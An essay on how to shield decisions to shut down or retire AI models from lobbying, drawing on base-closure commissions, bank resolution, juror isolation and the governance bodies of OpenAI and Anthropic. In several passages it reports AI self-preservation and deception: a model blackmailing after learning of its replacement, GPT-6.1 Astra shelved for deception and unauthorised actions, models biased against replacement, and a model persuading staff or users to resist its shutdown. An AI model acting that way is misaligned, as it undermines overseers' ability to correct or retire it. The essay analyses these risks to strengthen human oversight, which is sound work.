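In 1977 Congress made large base closures so slow and so easy to challenge in court that they practically stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* reports that virtually no domestic bases closed between 1976 and 1988. Every base had a member of Congress to fight for it, and colleagues with bases of their own had good reason to help.

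Congress broke the deadlock in 1988 by giving the choice to an independent commission. Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* describes the procedure as it stood by the last round, in 2005:

1. The Defense Department compares its bases with a 20-year plan for the armed forces and proposes a list of closures.
2. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviews the department's data.
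3. The commission visits bases, holds public hearings and may add or remove bases, usually over about four months.
4. The president accepts the whole list or sends it back to the commission.
5. Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list. If it does nothing, the closures go ahead.
6. The department starts the closures within two years and finishes within six.

Neither the president nor Congress can take individual bases off the list. According to Roll Call's *Who Made Who* (2015), the aim was to stop any state from gaining an advantage through its influence in Congress or better lobbying.

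This works because the members who stand to lose a base are outnumbered. The first commission recommended closing 86 bases, according to GAO. Even if each had been in a different House district, the other 349 members would have lost nothing. A member who wanted to save one base had to persuade a majority to save all 86, or two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoed the attempt. Members also couldn't trade votes on individual bases, because they voted only on the whole list. In 2005 an attempt to block that year's list failed in the House by 324 votes to 85.

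Bundling got the bases closed, but it couldn't ensure that the lists were good. The first four commissions made 499 recommendations, and 451 of them led to action. The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) reports that the five rounds cut the Defense Department's infrastructure by an average of about 5% each, measured by replacement cost. The department claims savings of $12 billion a year, but GAO concluded in 2022 that the estimate was probably out of date, and the department admitted that its records were incomplete. By 2020 the five rounds had cost $64.5 billion, about 50% more than the commissions first estimated.

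Some of the lobbying moved to other stages. The defence secretary appointed the first commission, and after complaints of partisanship Congress gave the appointments to the president, with the Senate's consent. In 2005 towns and senators lobbied the commission itself, which removed several large bases from the department's list, including Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. The decision to keep Ellsworth open may have been right, since the commission doubted the savings from closing it. In 1995 President Clinton accepted a list that closed two big aircraft repair depots in California and Texas, but with an election approaching, his administration tried to keep the jobs there by bringing in contractors. Members of Congress from other states accused him of undermining the process.

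Congress has not authorised another round of military base closures since the 2005 round. That round was mainly meant to reorganise the armed forces, and its one-time costs rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion. The Defense Department asked for a new round in every budget request for fiscal years 2013 to 2018. Congress refused each time and regularly wrote bans on new rounds into defence laws.

The list protects a decision only after Congress has agreed to hand it over. Until a commission names the bases, every district with a base is at risk, so all the members whom a finished list would divide can unite against authorising a new round. In 2018 Congress took the opposite approach and passed a law that let state governors volunteer bases for closure. No governor had done so by April 2019, though the law was then less than a year old.

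### Bundling when one AI system is at issue

A government could retire AI models in a similar way, through an annual list covering several developers that would take effect unless the legislature rejected the whole list. This might suit the permanent retirement of older models, but it would be far too slow for an emergency suspension. The 2005 base-closure round took about ten years from authorisation to completion.

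A list would also protect the retirement of a very popular model less well than it protects base closures. Bases are spread over many districts, so no single base dominates the vote. Suppose a list of ten AI models includes one with 100 million users and nine with a million each. About 92% of the affected users would want to save the same model, and their campaign could also save the other nine, including any that nobody would have defended.

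Bundling works in Congress because members who lose nothing still vote, whereas people who lose nothing mostly stay silent in a public campaign. A list of AI models to shut down would therefore need a final vote by a legislature or a board. It wouldn't help a minister who decides alone and judges public opinion by the number of letters received.

When only one system is in question, a legislature could instead bundle future cases by adopting a safety test, with automatic suspension for any model that fails, before anyone knows which models will fail. Users would then have no particular loss to organise against. Developers could still guess which of their models were at risk and lobby over the test. The fate of the base commissions suggests that a vague fear of loss can be enough to block such a rule.

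The 45-day default could also apply to a single shutdown. If the shutdown stands unless the legislature votes against it within 45 days, the system's supporters have to win a vote, and delay no longer helps them. The rule against removing single bases is harder to adapt, because its equivalent would be a ban on exceptions for particular customers, such as the exception that let some American organisations regain Mythos 5 early. A ban would stop well-connected customers from getting favours, but it would also deny the system to a clinic that can't replace it and give well-connected customers a reason to fight the whole shutdown.

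Congress also let communities near a closing base set up a local authority to plan what happens to the land, and the department can transfer the land cheaply or free if they use it to create jobs. A government or developer could similarly pay for customers to move to another AI system, so fewer of them would have a reason to protest.

### Closing a bank before anyone can organise

In 1987 five US senators met banking regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, a political donor whose Lincoln Savings and Loan was under investigation. The government did not seize Lincoln until 1989, and the failure cost it roughly $3 billion. The senators were not the only cause of the delay. Regulators left many insolvent institutions open in those years, and in 1991 Congress set deadlines for closing failing banks. According to the FDIC's *Resolutions Handbook*, regulators must now generally close a bank within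 90 days of its tangible equity (roughly the owners' stake) falling to 2% of its assets or less.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000 and deals with failed banks. It starts work when the authority that licensed a bank warns that the bank may fail. FDIC staff collect the bank's records and ask its directors to let possible buyers inspect it. The FDIC then invites bids in secret, and bidders must sign a confidentiality agreement before they see the data. After the FDIC chooses the option that costs its insurance fund least, the licensing authority closes the bank and the FDIC takes control as receiver. In most cases, a healthy bank takes over the deposits.

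Most employees of a failing bank typically get no warning of its closure, according to GlobeSt's *The Devil's Triangle of Bank Failure, Part 2* (2010). The secrecy is mainly meant to prevent a run. *The Resolutions Process*, an older FDIC guide, explains that customers who heard of the preparations might panic and withdraw their money, which could make the bank fail sooner. *Bank failures and resolution*, an online guide, describes how the bank usually closes on a Friday evening and reopens under its new owner by Monday morning.

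The largest example is Washington Mutual, which had $307 billion in assets. Its customers withdrew $16.7 billion in ten days in September 2008. The FDIC held a secret auction, and JPMorgan Chase bought the bank for $1.9 billion. Regulators closed it on Thursday 25 September, a day earlier than usual because of leaks to the press, and the branches opened the next morning.

Depositors had little to protest because they still had their money and could use the same branches. Shareholders lost nearly everything, but they had no decision left to influence because the bank already had a new owner. US courts generally can't order the FDIC to stop acting as receiver, so owners who think the government has wronged them usually have to seek compensation afterwards.

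The procedure works less well when no buyer is ready. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of Friday 10 March 2023, a day after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and the FDIC at first promised uninsured depositors only part of their money the following week. Over the weekend, technology investors campaigned publicly for a rescue, and thousands of company founders and chief executives signed a petition. On Sunday evening the government guaranteed every deposit. Officials had good reason to fear runs on other banks, so they might have done so without the campaign. But the weekend gave well-connected customers time to organise, and they could still try to influence the outcome because the government had not yet settled who would bear the losses.

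Regulators are still trying to fix this weakness. In April 2025, the FDIC refocused its planning for large banks on the information it would need to sell a failed bank over a weekend or run it briefly while looking for a buyer (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). In October 2025, FDIC chairman Travis Hill said the agency's rules on who may bid were too restrictive for large failures (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

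An AI regulator could copy some of these procedures. A law could let a developer claim compensation for a mistaken shutdown but prevent a court from halting the shutdown in the meantime. This would remove an advantage developers now have over regulators. A numerical trigger would be harder to copy, because no measure of an AI system's danger is as simple as a bank's capital.

Providing an acceptable replacement is even harder. A dollar is worth the same at any bank, but many GPT-4o users did not accept GPT-5 as a substitute. Although the switch was sudden, they still had reason to press for a reversal because OpenAI could easily undo it. Surprise protects a decision best when the decision is hard to reverse. Mistakes also do the most harm in those cases, so a fast shutdown needs a prompt review afterwards.

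The decider may have to keep the plan secret from the AI system too. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 learned of its planned replacement from company emails. If a developer's staff use a system to summarise meetings and draft memos, they would have to plan its shutdown somewhere the system can't access.

### Restricting contact with the decider

Courts and agencies usually announce that a decision is coming and restrict who may talk to the people making it. In formal hearings, US federal law forbids interested outsiders from privately discussing the merits of a case with the agency members who will decide it. The ban begins no later than when the agency gives notice of the hearing. If someone breaks the ban, the agency must put the conversation on the public record, where the other side can answer it, and may rule against the responsible party.

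A well-known breach of the rule followed the air traffic controllers' illegal strike in 1981. While a federal labour board was considering whether to end their union's right to represent them, Albert Shanker, the head of a teachers' union, had dinner with a board member and argued against it. An appeals court called the dinner improper but let the board's decision stand because it saw no sign that the conversation had affected the result. The rule covers only formal hearings, so it did not apply when Amazon's chief executive reportedly approached the Treasury secretary privately about Fable 5.

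Central banks restrict what their officials say. Federal Reserve policymakers, for example, do not comment publicly on interest rates from the second Saturday before a meeting until the Thursday after it. This denies lobbyists hints about who is still undecided, and a similar rule would be useful for a shutdown panel. However, public pressure can still reach the officials through the news.

Judges can isolate jurors much more completely. During O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, the court kept the jury in a hotel for 265 days and controlled its news, phone calls and visits. The judge dismissed ten jurors, and some of the others refused to hear evidence in protest at a change of guards. Much of the country had already watched the police chase Simpson on live television before the jury was isolated. A panel of AI experts might accept a week of isolation, but few qualified people would accept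 nine months. The panel would also still need to question the staff who had tested the system.

In Britain, once police have arrested a suspect, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 lets courts punish publishers who create a substantial risk of seriously prejudicing the trial. In 2011 judges fined the Daily Mirror £50,000 and the Sun £18,000 for their articles about Christopher Jefferies, whom police had arrested over a murder that another man committed. The fines came seven months after the articles, when people had already read them. In the United States, the Supreme Court has made it almost impossible for judges to ban such reporting in advance.

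Rules written for newspapers may not fit an AI system. The British law covers communications addressed to the public or a section of it, and it is unclear whether a million private conversations, each worded differently, would count. A newspaper article is also easy to find and show to a judge, whereas a prosecutor would need the developer's conversation logs to show that an AI system had argued its case to users.

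### Whether people can ignore what they have heard

Experiments suggest that many jurors can't put publicity out of their minds when a judge tells them to, though courts often rely on them to do so. Ruva and Coy's *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me* studied 495 mock jurors in 96 juries. Before deliberating, jurors who had seen publicity against the defendant were the most likely to vote guilty, and those who had seen publicity against the prosecution were the least likely. Temple Law's summary for lawyers, *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019), concludes that telling jurors to decide only on what they heard in court has limited effect.

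For an AI system that is in effect the defendant, favourable publicity matters more than hostile publicity. In *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity* (2011), participants were exposed to news stories a week before watching a videotaped murder trial, and both favourable and hostile stories changed their verdicts. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt* combined 98 results from similar experiments and found effects in both directions.

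The order of the stories matters too. In *Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors' Decisions and Predecisional Distortion* (2012), some participants read the same favourable and hostile stories in different orders. While reading, they tended to lean towards whichever side the latest story supported, but the earlier stories had more influence on their verdicts. If people deciding on a shutdown react the same way, a rule that blocks only the last two weeks of a campaign may block the less influential part.

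Negative publicity has a modest average effect on judgments of guilt. The Jury Expert (2014) cites a 1999 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues, which found an average correlation of 0.16 between the two. That is roughly the difference between 58% and 42% of jurors voting guilty, enough to change the outcome of a close case but not a clear one.

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, and may take less care than real ones. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014) came closer to real conditions by having people judge a real case as it went through court. Pretrial publicity affected their judgments too, and the effect lasted through the trial.

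Professional training only partly helps people ignore information they have seen. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave American judges hypothetical cases that included information they were not supposed to use. Many judges were influenced by some kinds, such as a demand made in settlement talks, but managed to ignore others. A later meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues found that jurors were better at disregarding evidence when the judge explained why they should. So if 4,000 letters came from one account, a panel's staff would probably do better to tell members that than just to ask them to ignore the letters. It would probably be better still to remove the letters before any member reads them.

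### Judging a system before release

A developer can avoid much of this pressure by deciding before the public has used the system. OpenAI planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company's researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

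Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, it was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers might have liked the persistence, and if OpenAI had found the problem three months after launch, some would have built their work around it.

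*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that people used GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1, so heavily soon after its launch that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Withdrawing Astra would have taken away a product these people were already using, whereas shelving GPT-6.1 only withheld one they had not yet tried.

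Other conditions besides the absence of users made the decision easier. Former researchers had issued widely shared warnings, employees had resigned, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day amid new pressure over how people could misuse their models. Pressure at that moment therefore favoured caution. The cost was also limited, because OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

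A model can have supporters inside the company before it has any outside. Staff who use it to write code every day may not want to give it up, and they can speak to the decider directly. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that such a model must pass before internal use begins, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages. A decision at the start of each stage comes before the next group of people depends on the model.

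People can also campaign for a product that is not yet on sale, as families of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy did for the drug eteplirsen. They could do the same for an AI model if its developer advertised it months ahead, or gave early access to a few hospitals that then told others how well it worked.

Early tests miss some dangers because problems such as users' emotional reliance on GPT-4o may appear only after long use by many people. A developer could reduce this problem by releasing a model to a limited group for a fixed period, with access ending unless somebody decides to extend it. Users would know from the start that they might lose access, so fewer would make plans that depended on keeping it. The developer would still have to let access end, and by then the trial users would be best able to explain why it should continue.

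### Persuasion that began earlier

A persuader that has been active for months has already shaped opinion before any of these restrictions begins. If a panel barred all contact with the public for two weeks, its members would still hold the beliefs they had formed over the previous year. Some members may have formed those beliefs in conversations with the AI system.

A quiet period would help a little, because persuasion fades. If a conversation moves opinion by ten points and 40% of that remains after a month, roughly as in the 2025 experiments, a month without contact would leave four points. But if someone had talked to the system once a month for a long time, the total after the latest conversation would approach 10 + 4 + 1.6 + …, or about 16.7 points, and a month of silence would still leave 6.7. This assumes that the effects simply add up, which nobody has tested. More could remain,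 because the last part of the effect seems to fade more slowly in later measurements.

Courts deal with this problem partly by choosing jurors who know little about a case. A shutdown panel could exclude people who use the system every day, but it would lose members who understand what the system does well and what would break without it. It could also become hard to find experts who have never used a leading model, or an earlier one from the same developer. Deciding before release doesn't fully solve the problem, because the people judging a new model may have relied on its predecessor for years and expect the new one to be equally helpful.

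Restrictions could at least begin when members join the panel, rather than when a case opens. Members could disclose how much they use each developer's systems and for what. They could also agree not to use the system under review, or others from its developer, to summarise evidence or draft their opinions. If a member uses the system under review to condense 500 pages of its test results, the system selects what the member reads about it, which a ban on private letters would not prevent.

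## Protected bodies inside AI companies

Companies, not governments, have made most decisions to withdraw or retire AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some influence over such decisions to a body that is supposed to put safety or the public interest ahead of profit. Investors can't easily vote these bodies out. Employees are harder to resist, because they can leave and the company is worth much less without them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had full legal power to dismiss the chief executive and did so, but employees helped force the board to take him back within five days.

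### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI's business. Its directors had a duty to pursue its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and no duty to make money for investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

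Investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed it too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman to keep his seat.

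The dispute was about a person's job, and no AI system took part. But employees could make the same threat to stop the shutdown of a model.

### Why legal power was not enough

The board controlled the company's contracts and models, but it couldn't make anyone work there. Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's technology and owned the computers that ran it, so the staff could have continued much the same work at Microsoft, which had no duty to the nonprofit's mission. Even a director who cared only about the mission therefore had a reason to give in.

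Employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. It isn't clear from the letter how many people signed out of loyalty, for the money or because their colleagues had. Business Insider later reported that few of them wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. But the threat could work even if many were bluffing. Someone who resigns alone gives up a good job without changing anything, but employees who sign a public letter can see how many others might leave with them.

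The directors made it easier to organise against them by explaining so little. In 2024, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, that he had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever had also sent the outside directors a 52-page memo of complaints. According to Toner, the directors kept their plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them.

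The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. It also criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry, warning the people most affected or letting Altman respond. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't judge how well the evidence supports it.

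Toner's explanation is a reasonable defence of the board's secrecy before the dismissal, but a weak defence of its near-silence afterwards. US bank regulators also prepare closures in secret, but they usually have a buyer ready. OpenAI's directors had only an interim chief executive, Mira Murati, who soon joined the calls for Altman's return. A board planning to suspend a popular model could have another model ready for customers and staff, and show employees the evidence within hours, before a letter starts to circulate.

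Staff would have somewhat less leverage in a dispute about a model. They can't legally take its weights with them, so a rival that hired them would have to train a new model. That could take months, which might be long enough for the board to win some of them over.

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in 2024 that they had once thought OpenAI's structure might let it govern itself. They had since concluded that no such structure could reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit, and they wanted governments to regulate AI companies instead.

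### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and describes it as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The Trust's power comes from a special class of stock that lets it elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it could at first elect one of five directors, and later three.

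Anthropic set out a new structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), then sold shares to the public in November 2026. The company now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
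| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders control those seats as long as most of them agree. If they can't agree, their share of the vote follows the way the Class A holders vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders lose this share once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days.

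The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that they must first notify the board's nominating committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report reprinted by KSL. The notice gives management time to object to a candidate but no power to veto one. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, so a trustee who disagrees with the others could lose the seat within months. A governor of the Federal Reserve, by contrast, serves for 14 years.

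One of the Trust's five seats was empty when Anthropic listed its shares. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

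The trustees can't order a shutdown. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a model against management's wishes, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to instruct the chief executive or dismiss him. That might work for a retirement planned months ahead, but it would be slow in an emergency.

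Even the Trust's majority on the board has been fragile. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston dates it to 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The majority lasted only about a month, because another Trust-appointed director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The Trust's delay in filling it left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break most ties.

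The 2023 rules also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. A Harvard Law School paper, which Fortune (2026) described in June, called this power the key difference from OpenAI's structure. Outsiders couldn't check how large the majority had to be because, as loops noted in October, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

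The share sale seems to have moved this power towards people inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The trustees are well protected from Amazon and Google, but less protected from the founders and employees, whose work they are supposed to check.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of a new for-profit company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, had investigated the plan and let it go ahead after OpenAI made several promises to them.

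One of OpenAI's promises was to keep the Safety and Security Committee as part of the foundation. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This power is much more direct than the Trust's, because the committee can stop a release without replacing anyone. But the attorneys general and OpenAI wrote mainly about releases. It is less clear whether the committee could order the company to withdraw a model once people are using it, when a campaign to keep it would be strongest.

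OpenAI also promised that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Anthropic's directors must balance the two. OpenAI's rule makes it harder for a shareholder to argue in court that a shutdown was too costly, but the company would still lose the money.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but is not a member of the board. Most of the foundation's other directors, including Altman, sat on both boards when OpenAI made the agreement. The foundation also funds its charitable work with its stake in the company, which is its largest asset. If a shutdown cut the company's value by a tenth, the stake would lose a tenth of its value, a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trustees do not have.

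OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance. This gives the committee outside defenders whom neither the company nor the president can dismiss, but the attorneys general could also agree to weaken it. A critic of the arrangement told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked them to modify the agreement.

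The committee does not appear to have publicly overruled OpenAI's management. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, after its own researchers raised concerns. Nobody outside the company knows what the committee would do if it opposed a release that Altman wanted.

### How each body would cope with a campaign

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has removed the threat of mass resignation that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Their employees own valuable shares and could easily find work at a rival. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in a single sale. OpenAI's committee has one advantage over the 2023 board, which is that delaying a model gives staff less reason to leave than dismissing a popular chief executive. Anthropic's trustees can act only through the board, so a serious disagreement would more quickly become a fight over who runs the company. Many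 employees would probably stay if Anthropic's founders sided with the trustees, but the Trust might not survive if the founders sided with the staff.

Investors have little formal power over Anthropic. After the share sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in stock without a general vote. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), another Reuters reprint, quotes the company's warning that its decisions may conflict with shareholders' "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". Investors who bought shares after reading that warning should have known that a costly shutdown was possible.

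Investors can still apply pressure in other ways. Several of Anthropic's shareholders also supply it with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts cover when the company can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay. Zinner cautions that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that anyone has used them to influence the company. An investor can also bypass Anthropic's board and the Trust by going to the government, as Amazon's chief executive reportedly did over Fable 5.

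Anthropic could afford a short shutdown of its main product. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's account. A suspension that halved revenue for three months would cost about $8 billion, and the company kept about $117 billion from the share sale. A long shutdown would be much harder to afford. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. If the board kept the leading model off the market for a year, it would have to find that money with far fewer sales. The founders would also lose money. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth around $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, and would still own about $4 billion worth after giving away the 80% they have pledged.

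Users can't vote for trustees or committee members. They mostly influence a company through its sales, as they did when OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying customers. Management makes such decisions, and a protected body would have to step in to stop one. OpenAI's committee could block a model's return if it found a safety problem and treated the return as a new release. The Trust could only press the directors to act.

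A user campaign might also target the Trust's members individually. Shah's charity and Fontaine's think tank both rely on donors, some of whom presumably use Claude. If thousands of users wrote to those donors, the trustees could face pressure that rules about their financial ties to Anthropic would not prevent. The campaign would need to sway at most three trustees, since three votes make a majority even when all five seats are filled, and the trustees choose a majority of the board.

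### Employees who want models held back

Employees also press for more caution. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

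Two dozen sources can't show what thousands of employees think, especially since worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. But some of these sources have seen test results that no outsider has, so what they say about particular models may be more useful to a board than a much larger number of user signatures.

Employees who want caution have less bargaining power than those who want to keep a product. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, was his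 job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules, but the case shows how vulnerable such employees are. OpenAI could dismiss three people and keep operating, whereas dismissing 700 in 2023 would have destroyed it. People who warn about an unreleased model also usually have to discuss confidential information, which gives the company a possible reason to fire them, fair or not. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, the board will hear less from the staff who are worried.

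A 2025 California law protects employees who assess severe risks at large AI developers. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not give them the same protection if they tell a private evaluator such as METR. A company could fill that gap by naming outside evaluators, trustees or committee members whom staff may always contact, and by letting the protected body review any dismissal that follows.

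### The first people a model can win over

Employees could become a model's first supporters, because they often use it for months before the public knows it exists. An engineer may work with an internal model for hours every day, far longer than the conversations in the persuasion experiments. Nobody has published a study of how this exposure affects engineers' views on whether the company should shut the model down.

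Staff may support a model even if it never argues for itself. It may save them a great deal of work, some of them built it and want it to succeed, and their shares may rise in value if the company sells it. Deliberate persuasion by the model would add to these motives, and its effect would be hard to distinguish from theirs.

A board would not notice a hundred users devoted to an AI model among 100 million, but a hundred devoted employees out of 5,000 could include the people who run the safety tests and write the summary for the directors. They could soften its conclusions without signing a letter or threatening to resign. If they use the model to help draft the summary, the text may also reflect the bias against being replaced that Migliarini and colleagues found in most models.

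Mills's report is evidence that working near a powerful model does not reliably make people support it, since some of the most worried people work at the companies that built it. Their roles there may matter, because someone who spends the day looking for a model's failures will see a different side of it from someone who uses it to finish projects on time. A board deciding whether to suspend a model should therefore consult both groups separately.

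Companies could test whether using a model changes staff opinion about shutting it down. They could survey employees privately before the model enters internal use and again a few months later, and compare those who received access early with those who received it late. If the early group became much more opposed to a shutdown without having learned anything new about the model's safety, the board would have a reason to discount some of that opposition. Private answers would also be more informative than a public letter, because employees would not have to consider what colleagues might think. Keeping an older model available for everyday work would reduce how much staff lose if the company suspends the new one.

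The risk is greatest where employees have a formal say in how the company is run. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can jointly overrule the Trust, which is meant to check the company, a model with enough support among them could help weaken the Trust without anyone having to resign.

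## How campaigns get round a protected body, and how fair objections can be heard

A protected body depends on a legislature that can rewrite its powers, and on other people to fund it and carry out its orders. If supporters of an AI system can't change the body's decision to shut the system down, they can put pressure on those people instead. Andrew Jackson destroyed the national bank of the United States this way in the 1830s, and Turkey's president took control of his country's central bank by similar means. Some rules make an override slower and harder, but they also make a mistaken shutdown harder to undo. The people who would lose the system also have a strong claim to a hearing.

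### Routes to an override

| Route | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the law | A legislature, or a leader who can rule by decree | Turkey's decrees of July 2018 |
| Refusing renewal | Anyone who can block a new law | Jackson's veto of the Second Bank's charter in 1832 |
| Cutting powers or funds | Whoever controls the money | Jackson's withdrawal of the government's deposits in 1833 |
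| Replacing members as terms end | Whoever makes appointments | New presidents gaining majorities on US commissions |
| Threatening prosecution | A prosecutor, or an official who makes an accusation | The mortgage fraud letter about Lisa Cook, addressed to the attorney general |
| Refusing to enforce the decision | The head of the executive | President Trump's reprieves for TikTok |

Refusing to enforce a decision takes the fewest people, and in TikTok's case it took one president. Amending a law takes more people and usually happens in public, so opponents have a chance to argue against the change. A threat of prosecution can work without a conviction, because an accused official may face years of legal bills.

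Campaigners can choose the easiest route, so strengthening one protection may only move the pressure elsewhere. A panel with its own budget and members secure in their posts would still be powerless if nobody acted against a developer that ignored its orders.

### The end of the Second Bank

Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816 for 20 years. It kept the government's money, made loans and stopped other banks from issuing too many notes. The president appointed only five of the Bank's 25 directors, and private stockholders chose the rest, as the Supreme Court recounts in its ruling on Cook. By 1828 the Bank was the largest corporation in the country, according to *The Bank War* (Wells, 2023).

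Jackson distrusted the Bank but couldn't remove most of its directors. He could veto the renewal of its charter, which ran out in 1836. The Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, applied for renewal four years early because he thought Jackson would be even more willing to veto it after the 1832 election. Both houses passed the bill by comfortable margins, as Davies (2008) notes in *The "Monster" of Chestnut Street*. The bill contained seven of the ten reforms Jackson had asked for, but he vetoed it in July. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1819 that Congress could charter the Bank. Jackson replied in his *Veto message from the President of the United States* that each branch of government must judge the Constitution for itself. He then won more than four times as many electoral votes as his opponent, Henry Clay.

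Jackson acted before the charter expired. The Bank's founding act let the Treasury secretary move the government's deposits elsewhere. Jackson dismissed a secretary who refused to move them, and the replacement, Roger Taney, gave the order in late 1833. The Bank's deposits fell from $7.5 million in November to about $2 million in March. Taney owned shares in one of the seven banks that first received the money.

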